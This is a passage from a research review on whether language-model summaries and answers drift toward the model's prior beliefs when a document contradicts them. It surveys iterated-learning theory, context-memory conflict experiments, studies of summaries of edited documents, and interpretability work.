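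The outside world can also shape the result. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, had chains of people learn and pass on made-up names for 36 squares of different sizes and shades. The names were random at first. When the sizes fell into two clusters, after 20 people the names mostly separated small squares from large ones. When the shades fell into two clusters, the names separated dark from light. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the names scored about 0.7 for the clustered feature and less than 0.1 for the other. Each arrangement had only two chains, but they agreed. These learners saw the squares as well as the previous person's words, so information that didn't come from anyone's prior kept entering the chain.

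Other results describe ways to stop the decay. According to *Iterated learning in dynamic social networks*, a chain can preserve information indefinitely if each learner passes on slightly more data than the last, and access to earlier sources also helps. In *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025), a chain does as well as a single learner who has seen all the evidence if learners pass on their whole posterior, including how confident they are, and the next learner uses it as a prior. In the seal example, a reteller would write "probably seals, though I have my doubts" instead of choosing a version.

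### What the theory predicts for a summarizer

A model with the whole document in its prompt reads it with very little noise. If the chance of a slip in the story about the seals were one in a thousand instead of one in ten, the posterior for seals would be 99.6 percent after one reading, despite the prior. The theory therefore predicts almost no drift in a single summary of a clear text.

An exception is a claim so improbable that a mistake in the text is the better explanation. A doctor who reads that a patient's temperature was 73°C will assume that somebody swapped the digits of 37. If a claim has a prior probability of one in 10,000 and the slip rate is one in 1,000, Bayes' rule gives the printed claim a posterior probability of about 9 percent. Whether to trust the text depends on how the claim's prior probability compares with the chance of an error, so even a low error rate can justify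 doubting a very improbable claim.

The likelihood may also explain why odd details seem to survive retelling better when they resemble nothing familiar. A careless copyist could turn a fishing trip into a seal hunt, but hardly anyone would write by accident that something black came out of a man's mouth.

A summary could also drift without any misreading. The participants who reproduced fish were estimating the width of a fish from a glimpse. A reader of the invented vitamin trial might likewise be estimating what vitamins do, with the trial as one imperfect measurement. If the trial found a 12 percent rise in mortality, earlier knowledge points to no effect, and the two deserve equal weight, the best estimate of the vitamin's effect is a 6 percent rise, but a summary of the trial should still report 12 percent. Even if the text were clear and the model read it perfectly, its summary could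 drift if training had taught it to report what is most likely true when the user wanted what the document says.

Language models needn't follow Bayes' rule. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), which uses such chains to measure what models expect, warns that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. But *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites work in which learners that don't use Bayes' rule show dynamics similar to those of Bayesian learners, because they too learn and reproduce information imperfectly. The theory gives a reason to look for drift and a rough idea of where it should be largest, but it can't predict how much weight a particular model gives its source.

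### Why a short summary should keep the surprises

A summarizer also has to decide what to leave out, and that choice should move the summary away from the prior. Suppose the vitamin report contains two equally important findings, and the summary has room for one. Before reading it, the reader thinks there is a 95 percent chance that volunteers tolerated the pills well and a 5 percent chance that more of them died. If the summary leaves out the first finding, the reader will probably guess it correctly, but if it leaves out the second, the reader will almost certainly assume that deaths did not increase.

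In information theory, the *surprisal* of a claim, −log₂ P(claim), measures in bits how unexpected it is. An expected finding with probability 0.95 carries about 0.07 bits, and an unexpected one with probability 0.05 carries about 4.3. A summary meant to let its reader reconstruct the source should therefore keep the surprising claims and drop what the reader could have guessed.

The argument depends on the reader having the same prior as the summarizer. A newcomer to medicine might need the ordinary facts more than the strange one. The argument also depends on the summarizer having this aim. A model that has learned to imitate typical summaries may write what they usually contain, which is by definition unsurprising.

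In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) trained a summarizer with this kind of aim. Their model, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads a scientific paper in pieces of about 500 tokens (words or parts of words). After each piece, it rewrites a running summary of at most 500 tokens. During training, a second model estimates how probable the correct answers to later questions are, with and without the summary. The summarizer's reward includes the difference, so information that the second model could have guessed adds little to the reward.

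Jeong and colleagues also argue that this reward is dangerous on its own, because many different summaries allow equally good predictions and so receive the same reward. If the later questions ask only about mortality, "More people died in the vitamin group" receives the same reward as "More people died in the vitamin group of this double-blind trial", even if the report never mentions blinding. Their lemma is that a model can therefore add plausible inventions from its prior without losing reward. To justify this, they split a summary into a part that comes from the source and a part that the model makes up based on the first. The made-up part changes neither the quality of the predictions nor the reward.

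This shows that the reward does not penalize invention, but not that it encourages it. The push toward invention comes from the model's original habits, which favor fluent, probable text and which this kind of training largely preserves. The inventions in the lemma are also additions. The surprising claim about mortality has to survive because the questions test it, so only details that no question covers could drift.

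To discourage invention, Jeong and colleagues added a reward for words that are more probable with the source in view than without it, so generic phrases that the model would have written about any paper get no extra reward. They then trained a version without this reward and had GPT-4.1 check the claims in the summaries. In summaries of conversations with a simulated user, the added reward lowered the share of claims that contradicted the source from 6.5 to 4.3 percent. In summaries of scientific papers, it raised that share from 0.6 to 1.1 percent. The danger described by the lemma thus appeared only in the conversations, where the model had to infer goals and preferences that the user hadn't stated, and where Bayes' rule gives the prior the most influence.

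The study includes its own chain of retellings, because when the model moves on to a new piece of a paper, it can see only its summary of the earlier pieces. A version with instructions but no extra training rewrote its summary up to 25 times in this way, and only 0.5 percent of the claims in its final summaries contradicted the paper. Almost all the lost information was left out rather than changed. A model that had to answer questions from the final summary alone declined 68 percent of them for lack of information and, judging from its score, got fewer than 1 percent wrong. Jeong and colleagues didn't record whether the surprising details were the first to go.

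## What models answer when a document contradicts them

In theory, a reader with a clear text should drift very little unless a claim is wildly improbable. Most of the evidence on whether language models behave this way comes from question answering. Researchers ask a model a question with no document in the prompt, then give it a passage that supports a different answer and ask again. They check whether the model now takes its answer from the passage or relies on its prior and repeats its first answer. Researchers call a contradiction between the prompt and the model's parametric knowledge, which it learned in training, a *context-memory conflict*.

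Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, set the pattern with *entity substitution*, which replaces a name, place, date or number throughout a passage. (Song and colleagues later did the same to news articles.) In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. Longpre and colleagues summarized such results in a memorization ratio:

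memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

If a model gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 60 times and something else 20 times, the ratio is 20/80, or 25 percent, because it excludes the 20 answers that match neither.

### An early disagreement

Longpre and colleagues found that their models often answered from memory even when a document contradicted it. The model T5 gave the original answer up to 20 percent of the time after training on general-knowledge questions, and up to 75 percent after training on questions about news articles. Larger versions gave the original answer more often. But much of what the models remembered came from their training for the experiment. The memorization ratio was about 30 percent on questions the model had trained on and 1.5 percent on questions whose answers had never come up in training. Models also relied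 more on memory if the passages in their training had often lacked the answer, which would have taught them to make less use of passages.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues tested general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023). They suspected that swapping single words made the passages unconvincing. For example, replacing Washington, D.C. with London produces a passage about an American capital called London that has the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." Xie and colleagues then had ChatGPT write new passages that argued for the false answer throughout. One described Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of France, with a royal palace. Models usually accepted these passages, 96 percent of the time according to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026). When given one passage for each answer, however,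 they tended to choose the one that agreed with what they already believed.

Both teams contradicted models with false statements. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) instead took questions that a model had got wrong and gave it a real passage with the right answer. For example, one model had answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, and the passage stated that it was cholera. Across six collections of questions, three open models kept their old answer in only 0.1 to 6.2 percent of cases. About a fifth of their answers were wrong in some other way, so ordinary misreading caused far more errors than the models' prior beliefs did. The figures may be low partly because a wrong answer is often just a guess, and the test did not require the models to be confident in it.

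Models were more likely to keep their old answer if it also appeared in the passage. This matters for summaries because reports of surprising results usually mention the expected ones too. A paper on the invented vitamin trial would probably mention earlier studies that found a benefit, and a model could report that finding instead of the trial's.

### Implausible claims

For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and altered the answer in each question's document by different amounts. Without a document, GPT-4o answered that the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, was 20 mg for treating agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg.

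| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

Across the test, models were less likely to adopt a document's value the further it was from the truth. This is roughly what Bayes' rule predicts, since a misplaced decimal point is a common error and 300 mg is a very unlikely dose. But the pattern also held for names that nobody would type by accident. GPT-4o accepted "Sandra Gumulya" in place of the tennis player Sandy Gumulya, but gave the real name when the document had "Sandy Bubbleyumya", which a reader might well take for a joke. This counts against the idea that models are less likely to replace outlandish details than slightly odd ones, at least when a question asks for the detail directly.

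When a model's own answer had been right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61 percent of the time and the 2024 version of Claude Opus did so 31 percent of the time. When the document was right, the six models kept their wrong answers only 4 to 7 percent of the time, close to what Kortukov and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues ranked Claude Opus first because they wanted models to reject false documents, but the same habit would be a fault in a summarizer. Their standard prompt asked the model to use the document but didn't say what to do if the document was wrong. GPT-4 relied on its own knowledge more when the prompt invited it to use its judgment, and less when the prompt insisted on the document.

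Models were also less likely to follow the document when they were more confident in their first answer. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the probability a model gave that answer lowered its chance of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Newer results show less of this effect. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, four of five models followed a single passage at least 94 percent of the time, whether or not they were sure of their own answer. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that models are hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or that people dispute, which are the facts for which a recent document is most useful.

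### How the task changes the answer

Part of the disagreement may come from the tasks researchers set. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) kept the facts constant and changed what the model had to do with them. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

To find out what each model believed, the researchers used questions with at least two acceptable answers, each backed by a real passage. They asked the model in several wordings whether each answer was correct, and kept a question only if the model always accepted the same answer and rejected the alternative. A single "yes" is weak evidence of belief, because models tend to agree with whatever a user suggests. The filter left 7,250 questions for GPT-5.2 but only 177 for the smallest OLMo model, so the models weren't all tested on the same questions.

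Each question then came with one of three kinds of passage. The first supported the model's answer. The second was a real passage that supported the other answer, as a plausible contradiction. The third was text that GPT-4o had rewritten to support an implausible answer. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to the gravity of Mars and an implausible one to a dance party.

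The five tasks differ in how much the model should rely on the passage. In the paper's example, the model believes that most people in the village of Kodimunai work in fishing, and the passage mentions jobs in IT, medicine and engineering.

| Task | What the model has to do | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Copy out the sentence that answers the question | The sentence about IT and medicine |
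| Passage only | Answer using nothing but the passage | IT, medicine, engineering |
| Memory only | Ignore the passage | Fishing |
| Both | Combine the passage with its own knowledge | Both answers |
| Two passages | Answer from two passages that disagree | Both answers |

All the tasks except copying were multiple choice, with four options. The next table gives the open models' scores, out of 100, on the two tasks closest to summarizing. The copying score measures overlap with an acceptable sentence, and the passage-only score is the percentage of correct answers.

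| Model | Copying: agrees / plausible / implausible | Passage only: agrees / plausible / implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77 / 77 / 85 | 65 / 29 / 38 |
| OLMo2-7B | 54 / 66 / 74 | 57 / 49 / 55 |
| OLMo2-13B | 67 / 67 / 73 | 26 / 16 / 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 / 71 / 80 | 79 / 47 / 43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78 / 80 / 81 | 87 / 70 / 42 |

Contradictions did almost no harm to copying, and every model copied implausible sentences more accurately than those it would expect. But most models did much worse with contradicting passages when they had to paraphrase or draw an inference. They could find the strange claim but often didn't use it in their answer. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones. Sun and colleagues describe this as the largest gap of any model, but their scores show gaps of 46 points for Qwen2.5-14B and 36 for Qwen2.5-7B. Still, such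 a gap in a leading model at the end of 2025 suggests that scale alone had not solved the problem.

Sun and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral-7B with weaker and stronger instructions to use only the passage, and they report that the pattern stayed the same. But their published scores for this task show the opposite pattern under the neutral instruction: Mistral-7B got 45 percent right when the passage agreed with its prior belief and 58 percent when the passage contradicted it, whether or not the contradiction was plausible. The large gap for that model in the main results may therefore depend on details of the prompt. Their analysis of wrong answers also covers only the tasks that call for both answers. In the passage-only task, a model that chose wrongly could have picked its prior belief or one of two unrelated options, so the results show that models make more errors on unexpected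 claims, but not that those errors move toward the prior belief.

The passage also influenced answers when it should not have. When GPT-5.2 had to ignore the passage and answer from memory, it was right 89 percent of the time if the passage agreed with its memory, 34 percent if the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 72 percent if the contradiction was implausible. The model had trouble keeping the two sources apart, and a plausible document affected its answers at least as strongly as its memory did.

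Repeating the passage made models rely on it more. Sun and colleagues first added an explanation of why the contradicting answer was right, which raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on the passage-only task from 70 to 86 percent but lowered its score on the memory-only task from 26 to 4 percent. They also tested repeating the original passage until it was as long as the version with the explanation. Repetition helped the models follow the passage about as much as the explanation did, or more, and hurt their performance on the memory-only task less. When the models still made errors, they tended to give whichever answer appeared more often. A research paper usually states its main finding several times, so by this logic a summary should be fairly likely to get that finding right, and more likely to get a surprising detail wrong if it appears only once.

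### Biased judges

Researchers often use one language model to grade another's output because reading thousands of answers by hand is slow. The grader compares each answer with a reference answer, so it too should set its own knowledge aside. Sun and colleagues checked GPT-4o's grades against those of two people on 50 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.90 between the two people and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and each of them.

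In one case, the passage recommended treating a toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether people can treat a toothache without a dentist, and the reference answer was yes. The model being graded repeated the passage's advice, including the claim that home treatment works. GPT-4o, the grader, marked the answer incorrect because the methods were dangerous, despite instructions not to check facts.

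This is a small sample, and training to avoid harmful advice might explain the toothache case as well as factual knowledge does. But a grader with this bias would be a serious problem for research on drift. It could mark a faithful summary of a surprising finding as an error, which would make drift look more common than it is. It could also accept a summary that replaced the finding with something more believable, which would make drift look rarer. Both mistakes would occur mainly in documents with unexpected claims, so they wouldn't cancel out in a comparison with ordinary documents. Human checks on a sample of summaries would need to include enough unexpected claims to detect these mistakes.

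### Reasoning from premises that contradict memory

Inference becomes harder still when a model must accept a strange premise and combine it with what it knows. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 (in its "Thinking" mode) yes-or-no questions about causes. When the premise agreed with common knowledge, such as that heavy rain causes floods, the models were right at least 90 percent of the time. When it contradicted common knowledge, their accuracy fell close to 50 percent, the rate for guessing. In one such case, the premise was that heavy rain makes deserts expand and the question was whether it promotes cactus growth. The expected answer is yes, but a model that says no may have taken the question to be about the real world.

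Logic problems leave less room for this confusion, because the model only has to decide whether a conclusion follows. Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, gave 11 models problems with believable or unbelievable conclusions and told them to ignore whether the statements were true. The models averaged 72 percent when the conclusion was believable and 58 percent when it was unbelievable. People make the same kind of error, which psychologists call *belief bias*.

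Negation widened the gap, but longer chains of reasoning didn't. The gap was minimal on the simplest arguments ("if A then B; A; therefore B") but exceeded 30 points on some that involved "not". When the models first had to state whether the conclusion was believable, the average gap fell to 7 points. Asking a summarizer to first identify the claims it doubts might help similarly, although these experiments didn't involve summaries.

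### Training that improves answers and weakens reading

A model can get better at answering questions about documents while relying less on the documents' contents. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in *on-policy distillation*, which trains a small "student" model with a larger "teacher". The student writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each next word closer to the teacher's.

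The student model was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and the questions were about research papers on language processing. Xu and colleagues changed one fact in each paper so that the right answer changed, updated every other mention of that fact to match, and left the rest unchanged. They also made versions with the key evidence deleted, to test whether the model would respond that it couldn't answer.

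| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original paper | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Correct on the edited paper | 44.5% | 39.2% |
| Still gave the original answer after the edit | 20.1% | 35.8% |
| Declined to answer when the evidence was missing | 22.0% | 14.4% |
| Claims in its answers that the paper supported | 69.8% | 57.0% |

The third row, which Xu and colleagues call *evidence bypass*, counts only questions that the model had answered correctly on the original paper. An ordinary test, which uses only original papers, would have recorded an improvement. The student also did better on paraphrased papers, so it hadn't become more sensitive to wording in general. It did worse when the evidence was changed or removed. A second set of questions showed a smaller effect in the same direction.

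Xu and colleagues also measured how strongly the student preferred the original answer before distillation, with no paper in the prompt. Training raised bypass by about 5 percentage points in the quarter of questions where that preference was weakest and by about 20 points in the quarter where it was strongest. Awkward editing would not explain this pattern, so the study is better evidence of drift toward the prior than a gap in accuracy alone would be.

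A likely reason is that the papers in the training set usually agreed with what the student would have guessed. The student could then write the same answers from memory as from reading the paper, so training did little to favor reading. When the teacher, but not the student, could see which sentence contained the answer, the student's bypass rate fell to 14.8 percent, below where it started. Training on pairs of papers with different answers also undid part of the damage.

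Even before distillation, the student kept its original answer after a fifth of the edits, far more often than the models that Kortukov and colleagues tested. This may be partly because the documents were full research papers, in which a small model could miss one altered sentence and fall back on a guess. Commercial models are much larger, and the study doesn't show whether they respond to this kind of training the same way.

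### What happens inside the model

Some researchers have looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers from a passage or from memory. Early work focused on *attention heads*, components that carry information from one word in the prompt to another. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) recounts that Yu and colleagues reported in 2023 that some heads promote the answer in the prompt and others promote the memorized one. In 2025, Li and colleagues found that heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly. If so, turning off a head that promotes memorized answers would not reliably make a model faithful to the passage.

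Other work describes two ways a model can fail to follow the passage. Attention heads that should copy from the passage may fail to retain its information while the model writes, and the *feed-forward* layers, another part of the network, may then overwrite that information with stored knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites both as established mechanisms.

A model carries a long list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer updates it. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) identified one direction in this list that corresponds to whether the model answers from the passage or from memory. Shifting the numbers along that direction moved answers toward one source or the other. A direction learned from simple factual conflicts also worked when models had to use retrieved documents or follow rules. This suggests that models have something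 like a general preference for outside information, which training or a prompt might raise or lower. The study doesn't show how strong that preference is when a model writes an ordinary summary.

Models can also detect that a statement in the prompt is false. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted to train a model to accept false statements, and needed to tell whether it accepted them or was only answering as if they were true. They used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates a model's internal activity at a given layer into a ranked list of associated words. At each middle layer, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked words were on a list of English and Chinese terms such as "false", "wrong" and "mistake".

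They first applied the lens to an unmodified model, Qwen3-8B, just after it had processed a single statement in its instructions. The lens found an average of 0.534 such words per layer when the statement was false, or about one for every two layers, and 0.007 when it was true. The count also depended on what a model had learned. Some versions of the model had each been trained on thousands of documents that presented one false claim as true. The average was 0.006 for a version's own claim and 0.324 for the claims that other versions had learned.

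At least one small model therefore detects some false statements as it reads them, before it has written anything, but that alone doesn't make it drift. When the unmodified model's answers accepted a false statement, they almost always attributed it to the prompt, which would be good practice in a summary. A model that detects a falsehood might correct it without marking the change, add a note or report it faithfully, and the lens doesn't show which. Many of the statements also stood alone and were blatantly false, such as light traveling slower than sound. A surprising result in the middle of a long report may not produce the same signal.

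### Between copying and inference

A summary mixes the tasks that Sun and colleagues separated. A summarizer may copy one sentence almost unchanged and build the next from facts on several pages. If the results carry over, drift should be rare in copied sentences and more common in those that combine facts. If the vitamin report states that mortality was 12 percent higher in the vitamin group, the model can copy that. If the report gives only the deaths, 212 out of 2,000 with the vitamin and 189 out of 2,000 with the placebo, the model has to work out which group did worse, and its expectation that vitamins help has more opportunity to interfere. Short summaries would also be more prone to drift than long ones, because they require more rewording and combining.

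Question answering is still a poor substitute for testing summaries directly, and it could overstate or understate the effect. A question like "What is the capital of France?" prompts a model to recall a stored answer, which a request for a summary doesn't do, so these experiments may exaggerate how much models rely on memory. Some of their prompts also leave it unclear whether the user wants the truth or the content of the passage, and a model that answers "Paris" despite the passage may have chosen the more helpful interpretation.

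But a question also identifies the claim that matters, and a multiple-choice test forces the model to commit to an answer. When summarizing, the model has to select what to mention and how firmly to state it. If it left out the deaths in the vitamin group or softened the finding, experiments of this kind would not count that as an error.

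## Summaries of documents whose facts have been altered

Several teams have tested whether the prior affects summaries as well as answers to questions. They changed facts in documents, had models summarize the documents, and checked which version of each fact appeared in the summary. Most of this work used BART and PEGASUS, small models from around 2020. Their developers had *fine-tuned* them to summarize by training them further on many thousands of news articles paired with summaries. Few studies have tested recent chatbots this way, and Zahraei and colleagues came closest to a direct test with their matched documents.

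### French athletes with Japanese names

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, used the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of more than 9,000 people, each of which states the person's nationality. They replaced the person's name with the name of somebody from another country and left the rest unchanged. One biography describes Antoine Richard, a French sprinter who won several French titles. When they changed his name to Naoki Tsukahara, BART wrote in its summary that he "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother", though the paragraph mentions neither Tokyo nor his parents. The invented French mother would explain why a man from Tokyo held French titles, much as Bartlett's readers made up explanations for what puzzled them.

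Ladhak and colleagues counted an error only if the summary gave the nationality associated with the new name, so every error they counted moved toward the prior. They also measured the prior separately, before any fine-tuning, by prompting each model with "[Name] is a citizen of ..." and checking whether it ranked the right country first.

| Origin of the new name | BART summaries with the name's nationality | PEGASUS summaries with the name's nationality | BART's correct guesses from the name alone |
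|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 2.8% | 0.6% | 14% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 1.4% | 55% |
| Asia | 27.1% | 4.6% | 71% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 1.6% | 35% |

Across the 15 countries, the models made more errors where they associated names more strongly with a nationality (the rank correlation was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). This is good evidence that the errors came from the prior, because awkward wording would not produce that pattern. A reader who followed Bayes' rule would hardly have drifted, because the text states the nationality plainly and a Japanese name is no reason to think that "France" is a misprint.

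The error rate also depended on how surprising the combination of name and biography was. When the researchers put French names into American biographies, BART described the person as French in 5 percent of summaries, compared with 51 percent for Japanese biographies.

PEGASUS made far fewer errors than BART, probably because it copied more. It took about eight words at a time from the source, compared with about two for BART. BART also made fewer errors after fine-tuning on news collections whose summaries stay closer to the articles, but its remaining errors followed the prior even more closely, with correlations above 0.9. This agrees with the question-answering results, in which models copied surprising sentences accurately but had more trouble rephrasing them.

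Because the names belonged to real people, BART might have memorized those people's nationalities. Ladhak and colleagues repeated the test with names from outside Wikipedia. BART still gave the nationality associated with the name in 32 percent of summaries with Vietnamese names and 26 percent with Chinese names, so a general association between names and countries was enough to cause the error. For French and German names, the rates were only 2 and 4 percent, compared with averages of roughly 17 and 11 percent across the main test's country-by-country figures. Much of the error with European names may therefore have come from memorized facts about particular people.

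Nationality is a narrow test, and both models are old. *AdvSumm* (2025) reused it to evaluate a new training method, but again on BART.

### Articles newer than the model

Some facts change without any editing. Cheang and colleagues, whose PEGASUS example demoted President Biden to vice president, collected real BBC and CNN articles from 2020 to 2022, after the models' training data ended. They chose articles about politicians whose offices had changed since 2019. Annotators compared each summary with its article and sorted unsupported material into three categories:

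- *Outdated* material had been true before the article appeared, like Biden's old title.
- *Factual* material was true when the article appeared but was not in it, such as "US President" for an article that has only "President".
- *Non-verifiable* material matched nothing that the annotators could find for any date. They also put ungrammatical sentences here.

The researchers compared PEGASUS with a plain Transformer, a network trained only on the fine-tuning articles.

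| Share of summaries with each kind of error | PEGASUS, BBC | Transformer, BBC | PEGASUS, CNN | Transformer, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated | 39.8% | 33.3% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Non-verifiable | 24.1% | 67.6% | 4.7% | 26.8% |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that general training encourages a model to write outdated information, but their figures support this only weakly. The annotators labeled 150 articles per collection, but the BBC percentages seem to be based on the 108 on which both annotators agreed. If so, the difference between the two models is 43 summaries against 36, which could easily be chance. On CNN articles, the Transformer made slightly more outdated errors than PEGASUS.

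The fine-tuning articles made a much larger difference. Both models produced outdated material about seven to ten times as often on BBC articles as on CNN articles. Maynez and colleagues' explanation probably applies here too, since models learn to add facts from the BBC training summaries, whereas the CNN summaries mostly repeat the article's wording.

One BBC article from 2020 mentions "the prime minister" and, in a different passage, Boris Johnson. PEGASUS wrote that "Prime Minister David Cameron" had defended the government's response to the coronavirus. Cameron had left office in 2016, but his name often followed that title in the fine-tuning articles, which date from 2010 to 2017. Naming the right person required combining two parts of the article, and the model used a familiar phrase instead.

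These articles are more realistic than edited ones because everything in them is consistent. But an outdated title is a special kind of drift. The model used an old name from its training data, even though a new prime minister is not implausible. A model with more recent training data would pass this test but might still change a surprising research finding.

### Swapped names and leftover clues

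Song and colleagues replaced one name throughout a news article and its human-written summary, and measured how well BART and PEGASUS coped. They call this ability *factual adaptiveness*, and they measured it in two ways:

drop in probability = P(old name | original article) − P(new name | altered article)

drop in faithfulness = score(summary of original article) − score(summary of altered article)

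For the first measure, the model was given an article and the start of the human-written summary, and the score was how much the probability of the name that came next dropped when the article was altered. If a model gave "Turkey" a probability of 0.8 with the original article and gave the new name 0.2 with the altered one, the score would be 0.6. A model that relied only on the article would score about zero. For the second measure, the model wrote its own summaries, and an automatic test called QuestEval scored how well each summary agreed with its article.

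With PEGASUS on BBC articles, the average drop in probability was 0.55 when the new name was fairly likely in that place according to the model, and 0.63 when it was one of the least likely. Unlikely names were therefore harder for the model, as we would expect if its prior beliefs influenced its summaries. But an unlikely name may also be rare or hard to spell, which would lower its probability even if the model had no memory of the old name.

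Song and colleagues then tested methods that are supposed to make summaries more faithful. The table gives their results for PEGASUS on BBC articles.

| Method | Faithfulness on ordinary articles (higher is better) | Drop in probability (lower is better) | Drop in faithfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.9 | 0.73 | 2.4 |
| Removing unreliable training examples | 33.5 | 0.68 | 1.9 |
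| A different way of choosing words | 34.1 | not measured | 2.4 |
| Training to tell faithful summaries from unfaithful ones | 33.3 | 0.73 | 2.3 |
| The same, plus altered articles | 33.3 | 0.13 | 1.2 |

The method that scored best on unaltered articles did no better than ordinary fine-tuning when a name in the article had been changed. Song and colleagues conclude that faithfulness to unaltered articles and faithfulness to altered ones are nearly independent. They base this on only four or five methods, but it makes sense because the text of an unaltered article usually agrees with the model's memory. A summary that relies on memory therefore still looks faithful, and standard faithfulness tests can miss drift completely.

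For the last row, the researchers enlarged the training set by a tenth with altered articles. This nearly eliminated the drop in probability without lowering the ordinary score. The drop in faithfulness only halved, and on CNN articles it barely changed. The added articles helped most with the kind of swap they contained. When BART trained on very unlikely names, its drop was 0.08 for such names and 0.29 for more likely ones.

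The drops in the table also exaggerate the problem, because Song and colleagues chose these swaps by how much each one lowered the probability in the model before fine-tuning. When they instead chose swaps by whether the model could guess the old name without the article, the drop with ordinary fine-tuning was 0.59 rather than 0.73.

An altered article can still contain evidence for the original fact. One article reported that police in Turkey had arrested a Canadian woman for Facebook posts about the president. The researchers changed "Turkey" to "Portballintrae", the name of a village in Northern Ireland, but the article still placed the arrest in the town of Kars and named President Recep Tayyip Erdogan. BART wrote that she was accused of "insulting the president of Turkey", which counted against it, although a careful human reader would also conclude that the country was Turkey. Only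 the version trained on altered articles placed the arrest in Portballintrae, and it may have learned to copy the new name and ignore the other evidence.

Substitution can therefore make a good inference look like drift. This problem is worst for well-known people and places, because their articles contain the most clues. A model is also most likely to have memorized these names.

### Names restored from memory

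*Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2023) found that models sometimes undid the researchers' changes to news articles. To study gender bias, the researchers made 20 versions of each of 683 articles, changing people's first names, pronouns and titles to make them read as men or women but keeping their surnames. They then listed every name in the summaries that matched nobody in the input.

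The tests covered BART, PEGASUS and three sizes of Llama-2 chat, a general chatbot from 2023. Llama-2's summaries contained names such as Mikhail Gorbachev, Erich Honecker and Richard Nixon. As an invented example, if an article had been altered to call Gorbachev "Linda Gorbachev", a model might change the name back to Mikhail. In other cases, the article gave only a surname and the model supplied the first name, which doesn't contradict the article.

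The published counts combine these two kinds of insertion. The total is roughly two to four names per 100 summaries for the Llama-2 models, so they probably restored altered names less often than that. Steen and Markert also warn that a changed name can contradict historical facts. If a document calls a Soviet leader "Linda Gorbachev", a model could reasonably treat "Linda" as a mistake.

BART inserted "George W. Bush" 315 times and "George H. W. Bush" 25 times. Many of the other names it inserted, such as Gorbachev, James Baker and Daniel Ortega, belong to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the elder Bush was vice president and then president. BART may therefore have inserted the wrong Bush in many of the 315 cases. If so, it produced the name that was more familiar from its training instead of restoring the original one.

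A model might also recall a whole article. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) compared a language model's predictions with and without the source. For some CNN summaries, the model predicted the next word very confidently even without the article, and the paper concludes that the model had probably memorized certain articles along with their summaries. Such a model can change an altered name back to the original because it is completing a familiar sentence, whether or not the altered name seems plausible.

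An experiment that edits famous articles mostly tests whether a model repeats text it has memorized, much as a person who knows a nursery rhyme by heart may read a misprinted copy and recite the usual words. Testing whether a model changes claims because it rates them as unlikely requires new documents, which it cannot have memorized. Ladhak's names from outside Wikipedia come closer to this because the model was less likely to have memorized facts about those people.

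Steen and Markert also found that a model's expectations could lead it to add information without changing any of the source's claims. After they renamed an executive in one article Melissa Levin, BART called her the company's first female executive, a detail that was not in the article. The phrases "first woman" and "first female" appeared 23 times in one version of BART's summaries, while "first man" appeared once and "first male" never did. By adding that something is unusual, a summary can reveal the model's expectations while making the source sound more surprising.

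A person's gender had almost no effect on whether the summary mentioned them. The measure was sensitive enough to detect a preference when the researchers told Llama-2 to focus on women. But a woman's name in a news article isn't surprising, so this result doesn't rule out that models leave out unexpected findings.

### Recent models and false findings

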